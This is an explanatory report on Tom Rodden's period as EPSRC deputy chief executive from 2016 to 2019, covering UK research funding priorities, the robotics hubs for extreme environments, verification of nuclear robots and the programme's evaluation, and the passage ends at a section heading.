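# Tom Rodden at EPSRC, 2016 to 2019: UK research funding for digital technologies, robotics and AI

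## EPSRC in 2016 and the post that Rodden took

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of research in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. It is based in Swindon, and most of its money goes to universities for research projects and PhD training. Tom Rodden, a professor of computing at the University of Nottingham, was its deputy head from April 2016 to January 2019 and was responsible for its research strategy. In that period the government put new money into robotics and other industrial technologies, and merged the research councils into a single body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). How much Rodden influenced EPSRC's funding in those years depends on what a deputy could decide.

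### How money reaches a researcher

EPSRC received its Royal Charter in 1994. Its two main jobs under the charter are to support high-quality research and postgraduate training, and to supply the knowledge and trained people that industry and other users need. Professors who want to pursue curiosity-driven research and ministers who want help with industrial problems can therefore both cite the charter.

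According to EPSRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2017-18* (2018), its sponsor department in government allocated it £1,067m for 2017-18, up from £930m the year before. EPSRC attributed the increase mainly to the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund (ISCF), which the government began in 2017 to pay for research on chosen industrial problems, and to specific projects such as the Henry Royce Institute for advanced materials and UKCRIC, a group of university laboratories for research on infrastructure and cities.

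| EPSRC research spending, £m | 2016-17 | 2017-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Royce Institute | 21.0 | 57.7 |
| UKCRIC | 16.7 | 53.6 |
| Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund | 0 | 25.6 |
| Information and communication technologies (general line) | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| All research lines | 679.9 | 789.8 |

The top three lines account for about £99m of the £110m rise. The general line for information and communication technologies, the closest to Rodden's own subject, did not change.

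Little of the remaining money was free for new ideas, because grants run for several years. At the end of March 2016, less than three weeks before Rodden started, EPSRC had committed £760m to grant payments in the coming year, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2016-17* (2017). This was about four-fifths of the £930m it then received. A year later the commitment was £910m, against £1,067m received. Anyone who took over the strategy could change new awards at the margin, and most of the effect on spending would come years later.

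The Council, a board of about fifteen people appointed by ministers, set EPSRC's strategy. In 2017-18 its members came mostly from universities, with others from BT, Procter & Gamble and the House of Lords. It met five times in each of the two years. The aims in its delivery plan for 2016-17 to 2019-20 were a productive, connected, resilient and healthy nation, which were broad enough to rule out very little. The chief executive, directors and associate directors made the narrower choices. They met most weeks as the EPSRC Leadership Team, ran operations and finances in line with the plan, and could consult a network of around thirty outside advisers. They turned the broad aims into programmes with budgets, and then into calls, which are invitations to apply for money on stated terms.

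Proposals then go to peer review, in which other specialists comment on each one and a panel compares it with competing proposals. When a proposal succeeds, EPSRC pays the university, not the researcher, in quarterly instalments on a schedule it sets in advance.

EPSRC followed these steps in order when it funded Centres for Doctoral Training, which train PhD students in yearly groups around one subject. It reviewed its existing centres in 2017, and the Council discussed the review and what to fund next. Staff used the findings when drafting a new call, which EPSRC opened on 17 January 2018 with £492m for between 90 and 120 centres, expecting decisions that December. The Council and the executive had settled the number of centres, the budget and the terms between them, but did not have to choose between one university's centre and another's.

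Ministers chose large national institutes directly, and EPSRC's task was then to deliver them. The government announced the Henry Royce Institute in its Autumn Statement of 2015. In February 2017 the Business Secretary announced £100m for the Rosalind Franklin Institute, which develops technology for the life sciences.

### The 60:40 target

EPSRC roughly measured how far it steered research by dividing its spending on research grants and fellowships into investigator-led research, where applicants choose the question, and strategic research, which addresses a priority set by EPSRC or the government. It had committed to spending 60% on investigator-led research and 40% on strategic research. To reach that split, it planned to rely less on calls with a fixed topic and deadline, and to let researchers submit their own proposals.

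The ratio moved slightly away from the 60:40 target. EPSRC reported 57:43 for 2016-17 and gave 2021 as the date for reaching the target. For 2017-18 it reported 56:44, but described itself as "on track to achieve 60:40 by 2019-20", which was earlier than it had planned. The drop was only one percentage point, and EPSRC did not explain it. The most likely cause is the new government money. Funds that ministers tie to batteries or robots count as strategic almost by definition, so each one pulled the ratio away from 60:40 whatever EPSRC did with its own calls. A head of research strategy in these years therefore had a target that favoured researchers' freedom, while the budget was growing through funds tied to the government's priorities.

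### Rodden before 2016

Rodden moved to Nottingham from Lancaster University in 2001. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for that use. He also worked on ubiquitous computing, in which computers are built into everyday objects and places, and on software that helps groups work together. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Thomas Rodden FREng* credits him with developing methods that are now a standard part of designing interactive systems. These include ethnographic studies, in which researchers watch people at work in their usual surroundings, and prototyping "in the wild", which means testing an early version of a system where people would use it. Rodden oversaw the use of these methods in air traffic control, banking, tourism and disaster response.

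Rodden had himself received research council funding for two large projects. He directed Equator, an EPSRC-funded national collaboration between disciplines. According to the University of Nottingham's *Pro-Vice-Chancellor, Research & Knowledge Exchange*, he and his Equator colleagues showed some of the first uses of mobile technology for tourists and worked with art groups on media performances. He then founded and co-directed Horizon Digital Economy Research, a Nottingham institute funded by Research Councils UK (RCUK), the partnership through which the councils worked together before UKRI. At Horizon, academics work with companies, public bodies and charities on problems such as the ethical use of personal data and the safety of young people online.

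This kind of computing research needs social scientists and outside partners as well as programmers, and it treats a system's effect on its users as part of the technical problem. EPSRC had a programme for such work in its Digital Economy theme. Rodden's curriculum vitae cannot show whether appointing someone with this background changed what EPSRC funded.

### The post

The University of Nottingham announced the appointment on 23 March 2016. Its announcement, *Professor Tom Rodden announced as EPSRC’s Deputy CEO* (2016), describes a new position alongside the chief executive, Philip Nelson. Chemistry World's *UK physical sciences body appoints first deputy chief executive* confirms that EPSRC had not had a deputy before, so Rodden inherited no settled duties. Nelson, a Southampton professor who was himself on secondment, welcomed Rodden's "knowledge of EPSRC" and spoke of a "challenging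 period ahead".

The challenge was at least partly the merger. The government introduced its Higher Education and Research Bill in May 2016, a month after Rodden arrived, and the bill became law on 27 April 2017. UKRI began work on 1 April 2018 with a budget of more than £6bn. It combined the seven research councils with Innovate UK, which funds innovation in business, and a new body, Research England. EPSRC kept its name, but its staff, assets and activities passed to UKRI. Nelson chaired RCUK throughout the run-up and led the councils' preparations. That work must have taken a good deal of his time, which may be why EPSRC wanted a deputy, though Nelson did not give it as the reason.

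According to the two annual reports, Rodden began a two-year secondment on 18 April 2016, working four days a week. He remained an employee of Nottingham, and EPSRC reimbursed the university for his salary, which was between £85,000 and £90,000 in the first year and between £95,000 and £100,000 in the second. He continued some of his research. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Director of Horizon appointed as Deputy CEO of EPSRC* adds that he would remain director of Horizon, an institute that the research councils funded jointly. In its 2016-17 accounts, EPSRC said it would disclose material transactions connected with its senior executives, and it listed none under Rodden's name.

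When EPSRC joined UKRI, its head took the title of Executive Chair and Rodden became Deputy Executive Chair. By then his two years were up. EPSRC extended his secondment to 30 September 2018, when Nelson's agreed six-month extension also ended. Lynn Gladden, a chemical engineer, succeeded Nelson (government announcement, *Professor Lynn Gladden selected as Executive Chair*). Rodden served under her until 11 January 2019, according to Research Professional News, which also reported that his next job was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

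The post continued after Rodden left. Jonathan Dawes, a mathematician, later took it on secondment from the University of Bath, according to UKRI's *EPSRC appoints deputy executive chair*. Charlotte Deane of Oxford, another deputy, directed UKRI's response to COVID-19 while in the post, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Charlotte Deane named Executive Chair* (2023). Rodden also had a role across UKRI as its lead for AI and e-infrastructure (the computers, data stores and networks that researchers share).

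### What a deputy could decide

The government's biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, describes his remit as research strategy, and Nottingham and Research Professional News use the same words. None of them specifies what powers this gave him. EPSRC's rules of governance show the limits of his authority more clearly.

Rodden was not a member of the Council, and EPSRC listed him in neither the membership lists nor the attendance tables of its two annual reports. Nelson, as Accounting Officer, was personally responsible to Parliament for EPSRC's spending, and panels judged the proposals. Rodden does not seem to have been responsible for operations either. When the chief operating officer, Andrew Lewis, left at the end of 2017, the board overseeing EPSRC's major building projects began reporting to Nelson instead, although by then there was a deputy who might have taken it on. Nelson did not assign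 the deputy any decision of his own in either year's governance statement.

The post still gave Rodden influence over the proposals that reached the Council and over how the executive carried out what the Council approved. This influence could be considerable. In 2016-17 EPSRC reviewed every research area it funded and set a direction for each, in an exercise called Balancing Capability. The Council, in EPSRC's account, "confirmed the suggested future strategies". Preparing those suggestions fell squarely within research strategy, so Rodden very probably had a large part in it, but EPSRC's account credits no individual. Accounts of other decisions in these years often name the collective body that took the decision without naming the person whose job was to prepare it.

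The merger made responsibility even harder to trace. EPSRC expected two or more Executive Chairs to be jointly accountable for each ISCF project within UKRI, and a deputy to one of them was a further level removed from the decision.

### Three kinds of connection

An investment can be attributed to Rodden personally only if a source names him as the person who proposed, led, signed or negotiated it. A quotation from him in a press release is weaker evidence, since senior officials routinely let their names be used in announcements.

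Much more often, EPSRC made the investment between 18 April 2016 and 11 January 2019, and no source identifies who pressed for it. Rodden's remit makes some involvement likely in such cases, especially where the decision concerned computing or the balance between research areas, but it does not show that EPSRC would have chosen differently without him.

Other investments came after he left. Some continued work from his time, and he may have helped to prepare them, but his successors and their ministers decided to fund them.

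The relevant date is that of the decision, which can fall well before the announcement and years before the spending. EPSRC published its delivery plan in May 2016, a few weeks after Rodden took up his post. It had already consulted widely on the contents, and the government had set out the four-year allocation behind it in March, before he arrived.

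## Priorities for computing and the digital economy, 2016 to 2018

In Rodden's first year, EPSRC decided which research areas should receive a larger share of its money and which a smaller one. The exercise, Balancing Capability, had begun before he arrived. On 14 April 2016, four days before his secondment started, Miriam Dowle, who managed part of EPSRC's portfolio in information and communication technologies (ICT), told a research meeting that EPSRC's thinking was "well developed", though it had not yet reached conclusions (Dowle, 2016, *EPSRC ICT Theme Update*). Rodden was in post while EPSRC settled the results, but he inherited the method and much of the preparation.

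### How Balancing Capability worked

EPSRC divided everything it funded into 111 research areas. About thirty belonged to ICT, from the theory of computation to displays, and a portfolio manager looked after each one. Between 11 April and 3 June 2016, universities, businesses and professional bodies could send in evidence on an area's quality, its national importance and its capacity in research and people, for which EPSRC wanted publications, reports and strategies rather than personal opinions.

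For AI, UKRI's *Evidence sources used to inform our research strategies* (2022) lists the results of the 2014 national assessment of university research, submissions to a House of Commons inquiry on robotics and AI, a Royal Society conference report on machine learning, job-market figures and an EPSRC workshop from 2015. Much of this evidence was two years old, a long time in machine learning, when EPSRC published its conclusions in February 2017.

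EPSRC gave each area a written rationale and one of three directions. Two EPSRC managers explained the directions to Irish applicants that April in *Introduction to EPSRC strategy and application process* (Nicholson and Salisbury, 2017). "Grow" meant that EPSRC expected the area's share of the portfolio to rise, through targeted funding or researchers' own proposals. "Maintain" kept the share the same but often called for a change in how researchers organised the work. "Reduce" meant that the share could fall without harming EPSRC's overall aims, though the rationale still protected excellent research. Because the directions concerned shares, an area marked "reduce" could still receive more money while the total budget was growing.

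Most of the process stayed the same for applicants. After peer review, a panel of eight to twelve people still ranked proposals in batches of 40 to 80. Research quality was the primary criterion and national importance the secondary one. An area's direction counted under national importance, where EPSRC expected applicants to take its strategies into account. Panels received a briefing on those strategies. Since the criteria had no fixed weights, one panel could give the direction more weight than another. An outstanding proposal in a shrinking area would still have ranked near the top. The direction probably mattered most close to the funding line, where a panel had to separate proposals of similar quality.

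EPSRC also used the rationales to decide where to open calls and to structure bids for new government money. The second use may have had the larger effect in 2017, when the industrial strategy brought in new funds. EPSRC said its knowledge of the portfolio helped it respond to them.

The 2016 refresh was EPSRC's last large review of its kind. The council announced in its bulletin *Balancing Capability* that from July 2018 it would monitor areas continuously and accept evidence all year, instead of holding another review in 2020/21. It has since renamed the approach, as UKRI's *Managing our portfolio and priorities* explains.

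### AI, robotics and human-computer interaction

UKRI's current descriptions of these three areas give the strategy and the reasons but omit the one-word direction, so readers have to infer it from the wording. They also don't help identify which computing areas EPSRC marked "reduce" in 2017. The descriptions of AI and robotics include later additions.

UKRI's *Artificial intelligence technologies* describes focusing activity so that the UK can "grow in international expertise", in theory as well as applications, which suggests that the area was meant to grow. Its reasons include industry's investment in British machine learning, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, and UK researchers' strong position in AI for healthcare. It also says that universities could recruit PhD students easily but had trouble keeping researchers afterwards, because companies offered better pay, more computing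 power and larger datasets. In response, EPSRC wanted academics to work on what companies had not yet noticed or could not yet sell, particularly where society would benefit, instead of imitating industry. It also wanted them to make AI decisions explainable and to check that systems worked as intended wherever safety or security was at stake.

The case for expanding robotics was similar. The United States, Japan, Germany and increasingly China were investing heavily, and EPSRC thought the UK could distinguish itself with basic technologies that several industries could use. UKRI's *Robotics* highlights transport, hazardous environments, health and social care, and manufacturing. Demand for training was high, and some doctoral centres were oversubscribed 14 to 1. The strategy encouraged researchers to show they had considered the ethical, legal and regulatory implications of their work. The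 government's challenge fund later paid for four hubs for robotics in hazardous environments.

UKRI's *Human computer interaction* describes a need to "maintain capability and capacity" in Rodden's own field, which already had a large and varied portfolio. The wording suggests that human-computer interaction was not among the fields that EPSRC, where Rodden was deputy head, planned to expand. Within the field, EPSRC wanted a higher proportion of underpinning research, such as models, methods and theories of interactive design, so that results from one application could carry over to another.

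### The argument over steering

Researchers had objected to this kind of steering long before Rodden's time. EPSRC introduced Shaping Capability, the predecessor of Balancing Capability, while its budget was falling. Jump (2011) reported the dispute in the Times Higher Education article *EPSRC starts to impose order on its universe*. David Price, vice-provost for research at University College London, found EPSRC's notions of quality and importance "rather ill-defined". He argued that it should fund the best researchers whatever their field, because breakthroughs come from the chance discoveries of talented people and never from foresight committees. Peter Knight, the incoming president of the Institute of Physics, said that physicists feared too strong a focus on short-term gains and complained that EPSRC had not consulted the institute.

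David Delpy, then EPSRC's chief executive, replied that cutting every field equally would be worse than protecting the strongest and most important ones. He said that EPSRC had consulted widely on its criteria, but admitted that it had not asked subject groups whether their own areas should grow or shrink. He saw no need to, because he thought chemists could not tell him how important chemistry was relative to everything else. In *Weighty ambitions*, Delpy (2011) promised that EPSRC would not stop funding any area and that excellence would remain "pre-eminent". John Fisher, who chaired an EPSRC advisory panel, told Jump that the changes would be no more than "10 or 20 per cent". Delpy conceded that EPSRC might fund a proposal that met a quality threshold and suited its portfolio ahead of one that a panel had ranked higher.

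The policy was still "controversial" when EPSRC kept it in its new strategic plan in December 2014, according to Times Higher Education's *Discovery and impact* (2014). The 2016 call for evidence partly met Knight's complaint by letting professional bodies comment on individual areas, but it did not meet Price's, because better-informed predictions will not persuade someone who thinks discoveries are unpredictable. The target of 60% investigator-led research was a more relevant concession to that view.

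Part of Delpy's defence in 2011 was that the government had no input into the decisions and that the UK had no strategic plan for science. This no longer held by the time of the updated AI strategy, which gives the government's industrial strategy as a reason for investing.

By the end of 2018 some computing researchers had a different worry, that other fields would crowd out computing within UKRI, EPSRC's parent organisation. At the December meeting of the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), an expert body in the field, members heard that EPSRC's ICT advisory team wanted ideas such as an annual call for "grand challenges". According to UKCRC's *Minutes of the Online Annual General Meeting* (2018), the aim was to avoid computing being "swamped by other areas of UKRI", which suggests that EPSRC was trying to protect the field. Earlier that year UKCRC and EPSRC had held an oversubscribed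 workshop for established and junior researchers, which led to two proposals for EPSRC's "big ideas" consultation. One was for research on making national digital infrastructure resilient to failure.

A year earlier, Newcastle University's *Notes from visit of Rachel Bishop Nov 2017* (2017) had recorded a related message, that areas able to demonstrate their importance to society would have the best chance of investment under UKRI.

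### ICT priorities and the data science projects

The ICT theme also had priorities that cut across its research areas. In April 2016 there were five: an intelligent information infrastructure, processors with many cores, photonics, "new and emerging areas", and "working together". The strategy for human-computer interaction refers to a newer set, which includes Future Intelligent Technologies, Data Enabled Decision Making, Safe and Secure ICT, and Cross-Disciplinarity and Co-Creation. Security and designing technology jointly with people from other disciplines had become priorities in their own right.

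Another priority was to involve people other than researchers. In *People at the Heart of ICT* (2022), EPSRC told applicants to consider everyone a technology might affect, including people who never chose to use it, from the planning stage onwards. Applicants had to show when these people could influence the project, and EPSRC expected their views to feed back into the research before the grant ended. In an accompanying example, a team working on interaction with autonomous systems sets up an advisory board with companies, a healthcare professional, a specialist in responsible innovation, a local government representative and members of the public. The board meets at the start, middle and end of the project.

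EPSRC posted this guidance in January 2022, but the priority may well be older, because the guidance mentions Pathways to Impact, a statement that applicants were already writing in 2017. It is uncertain whether the priority began under Rodden.

Priorities like these only influence researchers who are choosing their own questions, while a call on a fixed topic steers research more directly. In 2017-18 EPSRC announced £14m for five projects on new approaches to data science, including new ways to apply machine learning and algorithms for very large datasets. The Natural Environment Research Council paid £0.5m of this. The average award was £2.8m, compared with about £0.9m for each of the 61 fellowships on which EPSRC spent £53m that year.

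EPSRC had chosen to back a few large teams on a subject that matched one of its ICT priorities. Peer reviewers still chose the teams, but they could not move the money to a better idea in, say, programming languages. Price had objected to this trade-off, though here it was on a small scale. The £14m was spread over several years, while EPSRC's general ICT line was £68m in a single year.

### The Digital Economy theme

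EPSRC had supported research on the human side of computing since 2008 through its Digital Economy theme, which it led with the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Economic and Social Research Council and Innovate UK. According to UKRI's *Digital economy theme*, the average budget was £20m a year. The theme brought together computer scientists, lawyers, economists, artists and medical researchers, who were all expected to involve users from the start. Early on, much of the work went into building a community of researchers who could work this way.

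A Programme Advisory Board was the theme's main source of advice and also commented on research areas elsewhere in EPSRC. The theme's priorities helped shape EPSRC's strategies for human-computer interaction, ubiquitous computing, information systems and graphics, so its influence was wider than its budget suggests.

One priority was trust, identity, privacy and security. EPSRC wanted research that treated these as social problems as well as technical ones, since people may distrust a system that engineers can show to be secure, or fail to adopt a security measure that works. Applicants could study, for example, how a service might use personal information responsibly while leaving room for new businesses, or how to balance transparency against privacy. As this work grew, EPSRC collaborated more with the government bodies that give security advice.

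EPSRC last updated the theme's priorities in October 2020, almost two years after Rodden left. Trust and related topics remained one of five priorities, now with deepfakes, facial recognition and election interference as examples. The other four were content creation and consumption, research "beyond a data driven economy", a sustainable digital society and an equitable digital society. The last of these included how to govern automated decisions and how citizens could challenge them. EPSRC also invited proposals on COVID-19 and net zero.

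The theme closed on 1 April 2022 because, according to EPSRC, digital technology had spread through all its disciplines, so user involvement and interdisciplinary work belonged everywhere rather than in a separate programme. There is some evidence that the theme's ideas moved into EPSRC's other work. In slides on the ICT theme, Goodall (2024) listed people, digital security and trust, AI and data science, and sustainability as priorities, and used the names of three of the old Digital Economy priorities almost word for word.

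As of November 2026, UKRI's *Information and communication technologies theme* puts the theme's budget at £50m to £60m a year, and EPSRC is grouping its 26 research areas into seven portfolios. One portfolio covers people and interaction. There are also eight cross-cutting themes, including user-centred research and trustworthy ICT. Some Digital Economy grants are still running, including five networks funded until 2027. But the separate £20m is gone, and projects that combine computing with law or the arts now have to compete with everything else EPSRC funds.

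### Rodden's own statements, and Horizon

When he was appointed, Rodden told the University of Nottingham that he wanted "to create an environment that delivers world class research". In November 2016, he gave an hour-long podcast interview to Geraldine Fitzpatrick, a professor of informatics in Vienna. According to the outline of Changing Academic Life's *Tom Rodden on doing good work, metrics, failure, funding, and family* (2016), he worried about whether universities still gave researchers room to take risks, and about the pressure that institutions create with metrics. On funding, he said "I am not an income source, I am a researcher!" and advised researchers to remember that income is only a means to do research and to check that a funding model suits their kind of work.

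The outline lists his role at EPSRC but nothing on Balancing Capability or on which fields should grow. His remarks about risk and metrics concern academic life in general, and they do not show what he thought of the directions EPSRC published three months later.

Rodden was also still connected to the Digital Economy theme, which had funded Horizon Digital Economy Research, the institute he directed. The research councils and more than 40 academic and industrial partners had invested £40m in it. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when a research council borrows senior staff from universities, and EPSRC had rules for them. It required people involved in peer review to declare conflicts of interest, checked for conflicts when choosing reviewers, and kept peer review separate from funding decisions. For senior executives, the safeguard was the disclosure of transactions in the accounts, which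 listed none for Rodden.

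## Robotics and AI for dangerous places, 2017 to the 2025 evaluation

EPSRC wanted to strengthen robotics, but most of the new money came from the government, through the ISCF. On 24 May 2016, five weeks after Rodden's secondment began, Philip Nelson told MPs that the research councils, chiefly EPSRC, had £30m to £40m invested in robotics and autonomous systems. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the councils also supported about five doctoral centres and a £500,000 network linking the main university groups. They and Jaguar Land Rover had recently put £11m into five autonomous vehicle projects. Nelson said South Korea had been spending $100m a year for about a decade.

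Nelson wanted a national initiative of about half a dozen hubs, modelled on EPSRC's four hubs for quantum technologies. Universities would compete to run the new hubs, and the judges would consider how many industrial partners each bid brought. He thought the hubs would need five to ten years and "hundreds of millions" of pounds, split about equally between research and industrial use. His examples were autonomous cars, manufacturing, environmental investigation and surgery.

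The committee also asked how anyone could be sure that a learning machine would do what its makers intended. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on the Royal Society's machine learning group, answered that engineers could already prove some properties of fixed software but had no general method for software that adapts. Nelson agreed that the problem needed basic research.

The first new money came in February 2017, when the government announced £17.3m from EPSRC for university robotics and AI as part of its Digital Strategy. The government's *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector* gives as examples robots from Manchester that could work autonomously in nuclear facilities and tiny surgical robots from Imperial College London.

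### The four hubs

That spring the government set aside £93m of the ISCF for robotics and AI in "extreme environments", such as nuclear plants, offshore platforms, deep mines and space. It announced the recipients of the first £68m on 8 November 2017. According to the UK government's *Robotics and AI* (2017), EPSRC would manage £44.5m of this for four research hubs. Innovate UK had £16.5m for joint projects between businesses and researchers and £3m for 17 feasibility studies. The Natural Environment Research Council had £4.3m for ocean sensors.

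The UK government's *Funding for £84 million for artificial intelligence and robotics research* lists the hubs:

| Hub | Lead university | ISCF grant | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets (ORCA) | Heriot-Watt | £14.3m | Inspecting and maintaining offshore energy structures from the air, on deck and under water |
| Robotics and AI for Nuclear (RAIN) | Manchester | £11.9m | Decommissioning, waste, fusion, and extending the life of plants |
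| National Centre for Nuclear Robotics (NCNR) | Birmingham | £11.3m | Handling nuclear waste and monitoring power stations |
| Future AI and Robotics for Space (FAIR-SPACE) | Surrey | £6.7m | Robots for long missions with little help from ground crew |

Partners promised another £51.6m. The hubs' own totals were often larger because they counted several kinds of support. ORCA described itself as a £36m hub. The University of Edinburgh's *EPSRC RAI Hub Awards* lists £14.6m from EPSRC, over £18m from industry and £3.6m from the universities. The National Centre for Nuclear Robotics claimed £42m, in roughly equal shares from EPSRC, the research institutions, in-kind support and investment specialists. That total included £10m that one of the investment specialists had reserved for companies that might come out of the research.

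Nelson speaks for EPSRC in both government announcements, and neither mentions Rodden. The public record also attributes the idea of competing hubs to Nelson, and the research councils had already proposed a national institute in their written submission to the committee. *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), Technopolis and Ipsos MORI's evaluation of the programme, describes the selection as standard EPSRC procedure under pressure to allocate money quickly. It suggests that this haste and the quality of the bids may explain why two of the four hubs were nuclear.

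EPSRC set up the hubs while Rodden was there, with money and a theme that came from the government. He may well have helped fit them into EPSRC's plans, but neither the announcements nor the evaluators' account of the selection connects him with the hubs' design or the choice of winners. His university, Nottingham, was a partner in RAIN, an interest he would have had to declare if he had taken part in the peer review.

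### RAIN and the problem of proving that a robot is safe

RAIN's most advanced machine was CARMA, a ground robot that checks floors for radioactive contamination. At Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria, radiation surveyors do this by hand. The work is slow because alpha particles travel only a few centimetres in air, so a detector has to pass close to the surface. CARMA drives itself across the floor and produces one map of the room's shape and another of the radiation in it. It is meant for routine inspection and cannot work where gamma radiation is high.

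Development of CARMA began in 2016, before the RAIN hub existed, with money from Manchester, Sellafield and the National Nuclear Laboratory. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI measured its progress in technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system in normal use. RAIN took CARMA from level 4 to level 7 in less than two years. The team ran it twice in working areas of Sellafield's THORP reprocessing plant, on floors with known, non-hazardous contamination. These trials showed that CARMA could find and map contamination in a real plant, but they could not show how it would behave in every situation.

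Formal verification is meant to close that gap. Engineers write a safety rule in logic, such as "the robot must never enter an area above a certain radiation level", and check mathematically whether a description of the system satisfies it. In one form, model checking, a program works through every state that a simplified model of the robot can reach. If it finds a state that breaks the rule, it reports the steps that led there. If it finds none, the rule holds for the model, but the real robot may still break it if its sensors fail or the model leaves something out.

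Runtime verification partly covers this weakness. A separate monitor watches the robot while it works and compares its behaviour with the same rule. This checks the real machine, but only in the situations it meets, so engineers often need both methods. Matt Luckcuck's *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) draws on research in RAIN to give five general "recipes" for verifying particular parts of an autonomous system. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) also treats a robot as a set of modules, which is more manageable than checking the whole machine at once.

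A nuclear site also needs a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) cites a "strawman" (a draft for others to criticise) that Christopher Anderson wrote in 2022 for operating a RAIN robot. It also cites a 2021 white paper by Luckcuck and colleagues on principles for developing autonomous systems for hazardous places. RAIN's verification group talked to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the industry's safety regulator, about using robots. This work addressed the problem Jennings had described to MPs. UKRI later set up a programme on the wider subject, called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems.

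### What the evaluators measured

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI completed the final evaluation in 2023, although UKRI's *Evaluation report* page records an updated document on 3 July 2025. They combined three rounds of surveys, the last from December 2022 to February 2023, with interviews, 20 case studies and an analysis of publications and patents.

The evaluators compared successful applicants with those who had not won funding. They looked at how each group changed over time, which allows for some of the initial differences. But reviewers had picked the winners for their promise, and promising companies might have done better even without a grant. The samples were also small. The last survey reached 85 businesses, 50 of them successful applicants, and left out academics and organisations that might use the robots but had not applied. Some comparisons were based on 11 successful and four unsuccessful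 applicants.

The evaluators estimated that the programme spent about £112.4m of public money, including £9.6m for pandemic grants and a one-year extension into fields such as farming and construction. They estimated matched funding at about £87.4m, of which £49.7m was cash and £30.2m was in-kind support, mainly from businesses. The rest came from other public bodies.

Some of the matched funding may never have arrived. The figures for the hubs, £21.5m in cash and £30.2m in kind, are almost exactly what partners had promised in 2017, so they probably record commitments rather than contributions received. In ResearchFish, where grant holders report their results, the evaluators found only about £2m of industrial investment in the hubs, although those entries may be incomplete.

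UKRI's *Robots for a safer world* gives a much higher figure, "over £500 million of industry-matched funding into our community", without a breakdown or the period it covers. The figure might be higher because it includes money that companies raised from investors for their own growth, but UKRI does not say so. The evaluators' figure is safer to use because they show what it includes.

### Strong research, weak sales

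The hubs did best at research. They reported 1,334 publications, and the evaluators could match 722 of them to Web of Science, a database of academic papers. Adjusted for field, these papers had a citation score of 2.32, compared with 1.42 for British research on robotics in extreme environments and 1.12 for such research worldwide. The comparison is imperfect because a keyword search identified only 125 of the 722 papers as about extreme environments. The hubs also won more than £110m in further funding, but about 98% of it was public money.

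Projects run by businesses and their partners made technical progress too. The average readiness level among successful applicants rose from 3.3 to 5.7 between the first survey and the last, though the evaluators' text describes the gain as one level. Only four unsuccessful applicants answered this question in the last round. The financial results were much less favourable:

| First survey to last survey | Successful applicants | Unsuccessful applicants |
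|---|---|---|
| Median total spending on the project | £25,000 to £500,000 | £30,000 to £30,000 |
| Average yearly R&D spending on robotics and AI for extreme environments | £2.66m to £1.48m | £2.02m to £0.68m |
| Average yearly turnover from this work | £3.6m to £2.7m | £3.1m to £2.3m |
| Exports as a share of that turnover | 12% to 21% | 9% to 32% |

The evaluators thought the programme might have protected R&D spending, because spending fell by a smaller proportion among successful applicants than among unsuccessful ones. But the two falls were similar in pounds, at about £1.2m and £1.3m. The evaluators judged the effect on turnover to be close to zero. Successful applicants fell behind on exports by 14 percentage points, although the evaluators' summary gives the gap as five.

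Successful applicants had raised just over £1bn in equity since 2018, against £85m for the comparison group, but a few large deals can produce such a gap whether or not the grants helped. Astroscale, a Japanese company that removes space debris, accounted for £253m of the £1bn, and a large part of the total was corporate investment in companies that had joined projects as collaborators. The biggest commercial success, Wootzano, announced a deal worth over £300m in 2021 for robots that pack fruit, which is not work in an extreme environment.

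### Why few robots reached customers

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI attributed the slow uptake mainly to immature technology, cautious customers and regulators, and small markets for some products, especially in nuclear and space. The first explanation fits the hubs, which mostly worked at technology readiness levels 3 to 6 and had only a few years. Developing technology from those levels into a product that a nuclear operator will buy usually takes longer than a single grant lasts.

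CARMA had reached level 7 and had an obvious user in Sellafield, and the engineering company Nuvia planned to have it ready for market in 2020. The first version never went on sale because of what the evaluators call "commercial conflicts", rather than immaturity. Nuvia also worried that Manchester had created a spin-out company that would compete with it. The evaluators give conflicting accounts of whether Nuvia or another company, Ice 9, was taking the later versions forward. In another case, an AI company led a successful project on robots to inspect old mines beneath railway lines, but Network Rail decided not to continue with it.

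The programme's design was also partly responsible. The NCNR planned to supply new technology to Innovate UK's business projects, but those projects ran at the same time as the hubs, before most of the research could be ready. The evaluators had warned in 2019 that UKRI had made few checks on the industrial partners' commitment and seemed to have no contractual right to make a hub change course. Nobody had carried out a formal value-for-money appraisal. ORCA's industrial partners were unsure from the start what to invest in, and the hub spent more time than planned winning them over.

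The argument about small markets only partly applies to the nuclear industry. Cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites will cost an estimated £90bn to £220bn over 120 years, but there are few buyers. According to *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a software architecture for robots in safety-critical work, Sellafield holds about 85% of the country's nuclear waste. A robot company may depend on one cautious customer, and a machine built for that customer's buildings may not sell elsewhere. The government could have foreseen this when it chose the sectors in 2017.

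Nuclear sites did take up some of the work. Sellafield appointed a head of robotics and helped to set up a shared robotics centre in Cumbria, and Dounreay, a former nuclear research site in Scotland, sent RAIN's Vega robot into a radioactive drain in 2021 and 2022. But regulators want evidence of safe operation before they allow wider use, and developers need wider use to collect that evidence. The problem has continued since the hubs ended. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still describes the nuclear industry's use of AI as limited, because developers find it hard to demonstrate that it is safe for specific tasks.

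## AI and e-infrastructure across UKRI, 2018 to 2019, and the programmes that followed

The robotics hubs drew on one government fund, but by 2018 AI mattered to every research council. After UKRI brought the councils together that April, Rodden acted as its lead for AI and e-infrastructure while also working on EPSRC's strategy.

### What it meant to be UKRI's lead

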